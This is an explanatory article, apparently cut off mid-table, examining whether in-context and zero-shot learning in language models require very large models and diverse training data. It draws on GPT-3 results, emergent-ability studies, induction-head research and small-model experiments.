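# Do zero-shot and in-context learning appear only in very large models trained on very diverse data?

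## What is in-context learning, and what is claimed about scale?

In-context learning is a neural network's ability to use instructions or examples in its input to do a task better, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, may supply the fourth translation. Researchers noticed early signs of this ability in OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. It became widely known a year later, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier "non-sparse" language model (one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text), and it was trained on text from a wide range of web pages, books and Wikipedia. This led to a common belief that zero-shot and in-context learning appear only in very large models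 trained on very diverse data, and that they appear suddenly.

### Language models and the cost of training them

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a program runs the model over real text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

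The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. A model's loss is the average over many tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole process takes. A simple rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a good estimate for a model with N parameters and T training tokens:

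$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

Brown and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again, because the program must compute two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values inside the network. That adds four. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

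$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Brown and colleagues use a slightly more exact parameter count and get 3.14 × 10^23. The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer (the network design behind most language models) combines information from different positions in a text. Attention typically took less than 10% of the total computation in the models they looked at.

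Which of two models is larger can depend on whether size is measured in parameters or in compute per token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, counts only the active parameters in such cases. By that method, each training token takes less than a third of the compute it took for GPT-3, even though the DeepSeek model has nine times as many parameters.

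What counts as "very large" has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. So when a paper from 2020 or 2022 reports that only the largest models can do something, it is referring to models of a size that is now ordinary.

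### Testing with and without examples

A prompt is the text that a model has to continue. Here is a short one:

> Give the opposite of each word.
> hot → cold
> tall → short
> early →

The right continuation is "late". With two worked examples, this is a few-shot test. With one it would be one-shot, and with only the instruction and the word "early" it would be zero-shot. The number of examples is usually called k. Brown and colleagues typically set k between 10 and 100, because that many examples fitted into GPT-3's context window, the longest input it could take, which was 2,048 tokens. The older alternative, fine-tuning, trains the model further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, which does change the weights.

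Some earlier authors used "zero-shot" for any method that doesn't update the model's weights, even if the prompt contains examples. Brown and colleagues dropped that usage because it was confusing. Here, as in their paper, "zero-shot" means the prompt has an instruction and no worked examples.

A model might answer the prompt above correctly through task recognition, which means identifying a task it already learned in training. Ordinary text is full of opposites, so the two examples may only show the model which familiar task is meant. Now suppose the examples are "hot → th" and "tall → lt". The rule is to write the third letter and then the first, so "early" should give "re". Hardly any training text contains that exercise, so a model that gets it right has probably worked out the rule from the prompt, which is called task learning. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much of GPT-3's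 performance was of each kind. They described a spectrum, with translation near the recognition end, because the model must have learned French in pretraining, and unscrambling words or using made-up ones near the learning end.

### An outer loop and an inner loop

A network trained to predict text can also learn from its input. The usual explanation is meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones. The outer loop of meta-learning is training, which changes the weights. The inner loop runs inside a single prompt, where the weights are fixed and only the list of examples grows.

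Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write this down for tasks that consist of inputs x with labels y. The outer loop draws a task at random, draws a series of n labelled examples from it, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j),\; y_j\big)\right]$$

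Here f is the network and ℓ is the loss on one answer. The network labels the first input (j = 1) with no examples and the tenth (j = 10) with nine. If the tasks differ enough that no single fixed answer works for all of them, the network needs to use the earlier pairs when labelling later inputs to get a low total loss. Nobody programs in a method for doing this, but the outer loop may find one and store it in the weights. Kirsch and colleagues reserve the term "learning algorithm" for a network whose predictions improve as the list of examples gets longer.

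Ordinary pretraining text has no labelled tasks, but one can see the same structure in it. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) treats every text as the product of a hidden task, which the model must infer from the text so far to predict the rest. For example, a page that lists countries with their capitals is already close to a few-shot prompt.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) takes the idea much further, proposing that any data in which earlier material is needed to predict later material will produce some kind of in-context learning. This ranges from simple memory, through working out how the words in a passage depend on each other, to few-shot learning and beyond. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it would make the claim about scale trivially false, because a tiny model that links a pronoun to the right noun would already count. The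 claim is interesting only for the narrower ability to use instructions or worked examples to do a task that the model did not encounter in training.

### Four kinds of behaviour

Two models can give the same correct answers for different reasons. Kirsch and colleagues sort models by whether their answers improve with more examples and whether they can handle tasks they weren't trained on.

| | No improvement with examples | Improvement with examples |
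|---|---|---|
| **Copes only with tasks like those in training** | Task memorisation | Task recognition |
| **Copes with unseen tasks too** | Zero-shot generalisation | General learning |

They call task recognition "task identification". To place a model in the table, a tester gives it a series of examples from a task it trained on, does the same with a new task, and compares the first and last answers in each series. A memorising model answers well from the start on the old task but poorly throughout on the new one. Under task recognition, the model starts poorly on the old task and improves, since it needs a few examples to identify the task, but it does not improve on the new one. With general learning, it improves on both. With zero-shot generalisation, its first answer on a new task is already good. In practice, models show these behaviours to varying degrees.

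The scheme works well when researchers generate the tasks themselves, because they then know exactly which ones the model was trained on. When a model has been trained on a large part of the web, nobody can say with confidence that a task is new. The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because a model can pass a zero-shot test, in which the prompt contains no examples, without showing zero-shot generalisation, which is success on a kind of task absent from its training. For example, if a model translates a sentence on request, its pretraining may well have included thousands of translations.

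### Two measurements that can disagree

The more familiar measurement is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The tester puts k worked examples before each question and calculates the share the model answers correctly. This score combines what the examples contributed with what the model could do without them. A model that scores 80% with ten examples and 78% with none has gained very little from the examples, so the comparison with k = 0 matters more than the score itself.

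The other measurement needs no tasks. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its beginning, because there is more to go on, and the size of that improvement says something about how well a model uses its context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. The positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token passage. The difference is the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues subtract the early loss from the late one, which makes good scores negative; it is easier to turn the sum round, so that a higher score means more improvement:

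$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

The score is useful because it covers everything a model does with context and does not depend on a choice of tasks. But, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A recurring name, an established topic and a repeated phrase all lower the loss late in the context, though none of them is a new task.

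Because the score is a difference, it also misses improvements that are the same at both positions. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 over the passage and a larger model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both score 0.4, though the larger model predicts better throughout and may do much better on a few-shot benchmark. Olsson and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the first position the score uses. They suspect that the same drop is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. If so, two models with the same score can differ in ability.

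*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) provides the best evidence that few-shot accuracy and the loss-based score measure different things. Yin and Steinhardt disabled selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones, in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared two kinds of head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, while function vector heads carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. Disabling function vector heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy, measured on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters.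 For the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models of more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. A result about one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the score "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot performance.

### The claim in four parts

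Brown and colleagues hypothesized that in-context learning might improve strongly as models grow, because it draws on many skills stored in a model's parameters. The common belief is stronger, and it combines four claims that need different experiments to test.

1. In-context learning requires a large model. To test this, researchers have to vary size and hold the data fixed. One small model that learns unseen tasks from its prompt would refute the strict version, while leaving alone the weaker idea that larger models learn better. The GPT-3 series has roughly the right design, with eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. But by the rule of six, a 1,400-fold increase in parameters at a fixed number of tokens is also a 1,400-fold increase in compute, so the series cannot separate the two.

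2. It requires diverse data. Here the size stays fixed and the data vary, which the GPT-3 series did not attempt. "Diverse" may refer to the number of distinct tasks or to how widely they are spread: a million different additions of two-digit numbers are a lot of problems from a very small region. Since nobody can count the tasks in web text, the cleanest tests use artificial tasks, and someone then has to argue that the results carry over to language.

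3. It requires both together. Kirsch and colleagues state this version, for artificial image-classification tasks: enough varied tasks and a large enough model. The rival possibility is a trade-off, in which a small model makes up for its size with more varied data, or a large one manages with less. Only a grid of training runs that varies both can decide between them.

4. The onset is sudden. An influential definition from 2022 calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which does not settle how steep the change is in between. It also matters what runs along the horizontal axis. An ability may arrive abruptly as models get bigger, as the number of training tasks rises, or in the course of training a single model, and an abrupt change along one of these does not imply an abrupt change along another. The choice of measurement matters too, since a benchmark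 that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can stay at zero while the model's predictions steadily improve.

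## What did GPT-3 and its successors show as models grew?

The belief that in-context learning needs a very large model goes back to the eight models of the GPT-3 series. Brown and colleagues gave them all essentially the same design and the same mixture of training text, and called only the largest GPT-3. About 60% of the mixture came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages gathered by following links, 16% from two collections of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia.

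From 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each GPT-3 model is roughly two or three times as large as the one before, but the largest, at 175 billion, is 13 times as large as the 13-billion model. A sharp rise in performance between those two models could therefore be a sudden jump at some size in between or a steady climb across the whole gap.

Text prediction improved with scale without a sudden jump. The loss followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about the same proportion, and the largest models departed only slightly from this trend. Nobody knew whether performance on tasks would follow the same pattern.

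### Larger models gained more from examples

The clearest demonstration used an invented puzzle in which Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common English words, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to restore the word. Given only an instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model restored 8% of words. It restored 45% with one worked example and 67% with a hundred. Under the same three conditions, the 13-billion-parameter model restored 1%, 7% and 27%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model restored 0%, 1% and 4%.

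Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy on this puzzle against the number of examples. These "in-context learning curves" are steeper for larger models, and describing the task in words also improves accuracy. They call this case particularly striking, but they report the same general trends with model size and number of examples on most of their tasks.

To sum up the rest, they averaged the scores on all 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. The zero-shot average rises steadily with model size and the few-shot average rises faster, so the gap between them widens. They suggest, with a "perhaps", that larger models are better meta-learners. They also warn against treating the average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself, and the individual scores bear them out:

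- On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, few-shot and zero-shot scores are within about half a point of each other at every size. Accuracy climbs from 34% to 79%, and the examples contribute nothing.
- On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap widens to 16 points at 13 billion parameters and then shrinks to 7 at 175 billion, because the largest model already knows so many answers without examples.
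- On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, fill-in-the-blank examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% and raise the largest model's from 76% to 86%.

A gap in percentage points is also bound to be small when a model fails with or without examples. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, examples roughly triple the score of both the smallest model (from 1.8% to 5.5%) and the largest (from 14.4% to 41.5%), and they multiply scores by three or four at the sizes in between. In percentage points, the gain is 4 for the smallest model and 27 for the largest, which makes the largest look much better at using examples. The widening gap on this benchmark fits a simpler explanation, that examples help every model by about the same factor and larger models start from a higher score.

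The results on LAMBADA and the symbol puzzle are harder to explain that way. On LAMBADA, the same format hurts the smallest model but helps the largest. On the symbol puzzle, the smallest models barely improve when given a hundred examples.

### Steep on arithmetic, gradual on most tasks

The most dramatic results were in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each type, put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows few-shot scores, in percent, for three of their addition tests, the symbol puzzle, and HellaSwag.

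| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | Symbol removal | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 33.5 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 54.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 62.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 67.3 |
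| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 27.3 | 71.3 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 79.3 |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% across a fifty-fold range of model sizes, then reaches 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Three-digit subtraction rises similarly, from 9% to 94% between those last two sizes. The gap between them is too large to show how sudden these rises were. The steepest rise that the series places within a narrow range of sizes is in two-digit addition, where accuracy goes from 12% to 56% as the model doubles from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

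Memorised answers don't explain this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a "significant jump" in arithmetic between the two largest models, but it summarizes its results overall by saying that "for most tasks we find relatively smooth scaling" in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. Both statements are accurate. Scores improve gradually on many of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and on four of the five word puzzles. On the fifth, spelling a reversed word forwards, every model scores below half a percent.

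Other benchmarks are hard to classify as smooth or steep. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the few-shot scores from the smallest model to the largest are 52, 48, 47, 51, 56, 50, 61 and 73%, where guessing gives 50%. That could be a late rise or a noisy gradual one. The pattern is clearer on the third round of ANLI, a harder test of the same kind with three possible answers. The seven smaller models score between 33% and 36%, about what guessing would give, and GPT-3 scores 40%. Brown and colleagues estimate a random error of about 1.2 points on each of those scores, so GPT-3's gain is probably real, though small.

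### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls the steep cases emergent abilities, meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. On few-shot tests, accuracy is close to guessing up to some scale and well above it afterwards. The paper collects results from several series of models, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table gives the scales at which some of these abilities appeared. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

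| Few-shot ability | Series | Parameters at onset | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (average of all 57) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
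| MMLU (26 subjects) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These figures are approximate because an onset is the smallest model in a series that did better than chance. The true threshold may lie anywhere between that model and the next one down. In the Gopher series, the next one down has 7.1 billion parameters, so the range for the MMLU threshold is forty-fold. For Word in Context, the range is 62 to 540 billion. A model can also reach the onset while still getting most answers wrong. GPT-3's onset for three-digit addition is at 13 billion parameters, where its accuracy in the earlier table is 8%.

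Emergent abilities don't always require very large models. Fine-tuning a model to write out intermediate steps, a method called a scratchpad, begins to help with eight-digit addition at about 40 million parameters. Instruction tuning, however, began to help only at 68 billion parameters in a Google model called FLAN.

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, by how scores changed with model size. They judged that 67 showed the steep pattern, which they call emergence. Of these, 25 emerged in LaMDA or GPT-3 models and 42 only in PaLM. Smooth improvement was nearly as common, with 58 tasks. Another 45 stayed at chance for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the scores had no clear relation to size or the test was too small. Two of the researchers did the sorting by eye, and they acknowledge that "near-random"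 is a matter of judgement.

Surprisingly, the smooth group includes several simple arithmetic tasks, although arithmetic was the best-known example of a sudden gain. The group of tasks on which no model beat chance includes one called "cycled letters". Brown and colleagues tested a puzzle with nearly the same name, in which the model restores a word whose letters have been rotated, and their few-shot scores rise gradually from 5% to 38%. They used a hundred examples per prompt, whereas the BIG-Bench results in Wei and colleagues' main figure use two. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, an ability that looks absent under one test may show up under another. Researchers also disagree about how much the scoring method contributes to the sharpness of these curves.

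### Why an onset scale is not a fixed number

Wei and colleagues say the scale at which an ability first appears is not "an immutable property of the ability". Better data, design or training methods could lower it, and their collection has several examples.

On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models start to beat chance at about 2 × 10^22 training FLOP and 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models need about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beats chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and the largest LaMDA model (137 billion) do not. Its training used slightly less compute than GPT-3's and about half as much as that LaMDA model's. Much smaller models have since succeeded at several of the tasks in the table.

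Word in Context shows that a failure at one model size may not be permanent. GPT-3 scored 49% on it, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads text in one direction only, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's compute.

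So the onset table is best read as a record of particular models from 2020 to 2022. It shows that some abilities on these tests were not yet visible in small models of that period. It can't show that a small model of another kind, or with other training data, would fail.

### Size, compute and data moved together

Neither study tested whether diverse data are necessary. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same mixture of text, so comparing them can't show whether in-context learning depends on the diversity of that mixture. Brown and colleagues added books and Wikipedia to the web pages partly to make the data more diverse, but they report no model trained without them.

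Translation results are the closest thing to a comparison of training data within GPT-3. By word count, 93% of its training text was English. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, the model scored 39.5 from Romanian into English and 21.0 from English into Romanian. Brown and colleagues connect the general pattern of better translation into English with the model's strength in English. The pattern shows that a model's skills depend on its training text, but not that variety in that text creates the ability to learn from a prompt.

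Different model series differ in more than their training data. PaLM's data had more multilingual text and code than LaMDA's, and Wei and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its success on the 14 tasks. But PaLM also splits numbers into separate digits, and it trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Wei and colleagues say that isolating each difference would cost too much, because it would require training many large models. Question answering in Persian is the most suggestive case, since it appeared only in a model that had both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters. This fits the view that size and data are both needed, at least for a language that is rare in English-heavy text.

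The effect of size is also hard to isolate. Within the GPT-3 series, parameters and compute rise together, as the rule of six implies. The same is true of PaLM, because all its sizes were trained on 780 billion tokens. In the LaMDA and Chinchilla series, the largest models were also trained on the most text, so parameters, compute and the amount of training text all changed at once.

Chinchilla and Gopher differ in parameter count but not much in training compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text, so the total compute was nearly equal. Both do far better than chance on MMLU. A quarter of the parameters was enough when the model trained on more text, which counts against the claim that parameter count alone determines whether zero-shot and in-context learning appear. The comparison doesn't test the effect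 of diversity, because it varied the amount of text per parameter.

### Learning a task or locating it

Few-shot scores could also rise without the model learning the task from the examples. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), raised this objection within days of the GPT-3 paper's release. It argued that the examples may only "locate" a task the model already knows, which would be task recognition rather than task learning.

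The blogger nostalgebraist's criticism focused on arithmetic. If a model learned addition from its training text, it should not need 50 solved problems to know that the plus sign has its usual meaning. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth example could convey that the first 49 had not. It would be remarkable if the model was instead working out an unfamiliar formal system from the prompt, but the proper test of that would use made-up arithmetic with unusual rules, which Brown and colleagues did not try.

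The full results support the objection on two-digit addition. GPT-3 scores 77% with no examples, nearly 100% with one, and 100% with fifty. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 73% with one example and only 56% with fifty. If the model were learning to add from the examples, 49 more of them should not lower its score by 17 points. On three-digit addition, however, GPT-3 improves from 66% with one example to 80% with fifty, so the later examples helped, even if only by making the format clearer.

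The blogger also noted that GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a group of eight language-understanding tests, are nearly flat after the first example. The average score is 58% with no examples, 69% with one and 73% with 32. More than two thirds of the total gain comes from the first example, roughly as one would expect if the main difficulty was understanding what the task was.

Brown and colleagues had not claimed otherwise. In a footnote to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, they explain that their terms, including "meta-learning", are meant to be neutral about whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training.

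Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested the objection on French-to-English translation. They used Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered to customers, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version. It scored 18.7 BLEU with the original study's zero-shot prompt and 27.9 with ten examples in the original format. They then tried a simpler prompt that put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. With this prompt, Curie scored 33.3 with no examples, 27.6 with one, and 33.4 with ten.

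So on this task, a better zero-shot prompt worked as well as ten examples. The result covers only one language pair, and the original study reported 38.3 with 64 examples, more than the later study could fit in a prompt. But it suggests that part of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores comes from poor zero-shot prompts.

A later experiment also suggests that models use the examples in a prompt to recognize the task rather than to learn it. In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Menezes and Awadalla (2023) corrupted the translation examples in a prompt. Corrupting the source sentences made surprisingly little difference, while corrupting the translations could drastically reduce quality. A model would need both to learn how one language maps onto another, but the translations alone could be enough to show what kind of output to produce.

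This matters for the claim about size because larger models may improve in two ways at once. The same blogger, signing as nost (2021), writes in *larger language models may disappoint you* that a bigger model may be better at the task or better at guessing which task the prompt means, and that a few-shot score mixes the two. Readers tend to credit the whole gain to being better at the task. The post also points out that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well from a prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after fine-tuning. The extra size let GPT-3 do those tasks from a handful of examples with its weights unchanged, but it wasn't needed to do the tasks themselves.

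nost went on to argue that language models almost never switch from failure to success as they grow, and named GPT-3's arithmetic as the only known exception. That part of the argument did not last long. An addendum from November 2021 acknowledges early BIG-Bench results in which two of four highlighted tasks did switch on, at around 100 billion parameters, and the author no longer endorsed everything in the post.

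The word puzzles are the best evidence that GPT-3 sometimes learned a task from its prompt. Ordinary text contains few words with punctuation between all the letters, and the model rarely solved such a puzzle from an instruction alone, so it's hard to see what familiar task the examples could have helped it recognize. Brown and colleagues conclude that the model appears to learn these puzzles at test time, though they admit they can't be certain the training data held nothing similar. A model that can already spell and ignore stray characters may also need only to combine those two skills. Still, the advantage of size is hardest to attribute to recognition here, since with a hundred examples the 175-billion-parameter model scored 67% and the 125-million-parameter one scored 0.1%.

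## How small can a language model be and still learn from its prompt?

Models too small to solve the symbol puzzle can still learn simpler patterns from a prompt. The best-understood case is copying. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the model predicts "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues traced this behaviour to induction heads, which form in transformers with as few as two layers.

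### How an induction head copies a pattern

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just occurred again.

1. In the earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The position that holds B now also carries the information that A came just before.
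2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with this information at every earlier position. The match is at B's position.
3. The induction head copies B from there, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

A and B need not have appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", and a model is worse at predicting "Potter" there after it has formed induction heads than before.

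One layer isn't enough for an ordinary model to form an induction head, because the information that A came before B has to reach B's position before the head can match on it. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. When they changed the design so that each head could match on the previous token directly, one-layer models developed this kind of in-context learning too. The minimum size for copying therefore depends more on a model's design than on its parameter count.

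### The same score from two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, the in-context learning score (the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens) was below 0.15. It then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final score was roughly the same for every size from two layers up, but the scores of ordinary one-layer models never rose much.

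The rise came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is 1–2% of the way through for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The shape of the rise is less certain for the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. The timing probably depends on the training setup. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

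Olsson and colleagues also trained some small models on books alone, instead of their usual mixture of web pages, books and code. The same change occurred, so this form of in-context learning doesn't need a wide range of sources.

Disabling induction heads tests whether they cause the improvement. In small models built only from attention heads, this removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run the test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the heads and the higher score appear together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on larger models, using made-up token sequences. Without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

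Models with equal scores can still differ in few-shot accuracy, which Yin and Steinhardt showed depends more on function vector heads than on induction heads. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One matched words with their translations, and another helped sort short phrases into categories by looking back at earlier phrases of the same type. Olsson and colleagues give these examples only for that model.

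### Learning simple rules at 410 million parameters

Better evidence on learning from examples comes from Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?* They tested Pythia, a series of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on tasks made from randomly chosen tokens. A model can't have memorised the answers to such tasks from its training text. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on five of them:

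- **Copying:** the model sees ten tokens and the one that follows them, then some unrelated tokens, then the first ten again. It must supply the one that followed.
- **Copying across a gap:** the same, but with ten further tokens inserted into the pattern, different ones each time.
- **Labelling:** each example is a short series of tokens with a label. The label depends on which of two key tokens the series contains, among five irrelevant ones.
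- **First of four** and **second of four:** each example is four tokens followed by a copy of the one in that position.

| Parameters | Copying | Copying across a gap | Labelling | First of four | Second of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 70 million | 4.8 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 160 million | 51.8 | 8.7 | 40.9 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| 410 million | 99.3 | 45.2 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 12.8 |
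| 1 billion | 98.6 | 55.6 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 15.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 99.7 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 18.4 |
| 12 billion | 99.9 | 70.7 | 82.3 | 77.8 | 22.4 |

The biggest change comes between 70 and 410 million parameters. On the labelling task, guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so the 160-million-parameter model shows no sign of having learned the rule. The 410-million-parameter model clearly has learned it, so task learning can occur in a model with less than a 400th of GPT-3's parameters. Above that size, some scores improve and others hardly change. Every Pythia model fails the second-of-four task, where copying one of the four tokens at random would score 25%.

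These results seem to conflict with the finding that even two-layer models have induction heads, since the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has six layers but almost never copies correctly. Different measurements probably explain most of the discrepancy. A head only has to make the right token more probable to count as an induction head, whereas Niu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the right token is the most probable.

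How a model was trained can matter more than its size. Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters scores 89% on copying across a gap, well above the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. But it scores 35% on the first-of-four task, where the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 72%.

Niu and colleagues also found that models of every size copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones. They take this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads as a rule that applies whatever A and B are. They argue that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but still depends on the statistics of the training text.

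Whether the ability develops suddenly depends on the task. The 12-billion-parameter model could barely copy up to training step 512 of 143,000, but had begun to by step 1,000. There are no saved versions in between, so nobody can tell how abrupt the change was. Translating single words from a few examples improved gradually over most of training and with model size, and Niu and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the best score at each size.

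### Zero-shot tests in simpler language

A small model may fail to learn from its prompt because ordinary language is too varied for its size. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* by simplifying the training text. They filtered a large collection of web pages, books and other sources, keeping only passages in which almost every word came from a list of about 21,000 words found in transcripts of speech to children.

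Muckatira and colleagues trained 36 models of 1 to 165 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens each, some on the simplified text and some on ordinary text. The simplified text led to better zero-shot scores on tests in similarly simple language, and even some 1-million-parameter models beat chance. Their main results come from two other models, which trained on 22 billion tokens of simplified text. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks for the larger of these two and for models from the Pythia series and Meta's OPT series, which trained on ordinary text. For the simple-language tests, the researchers removed every question that used a word outside their list.

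| Model | Simple-language tests | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165 million | 64 | 56 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 54 | 57 |
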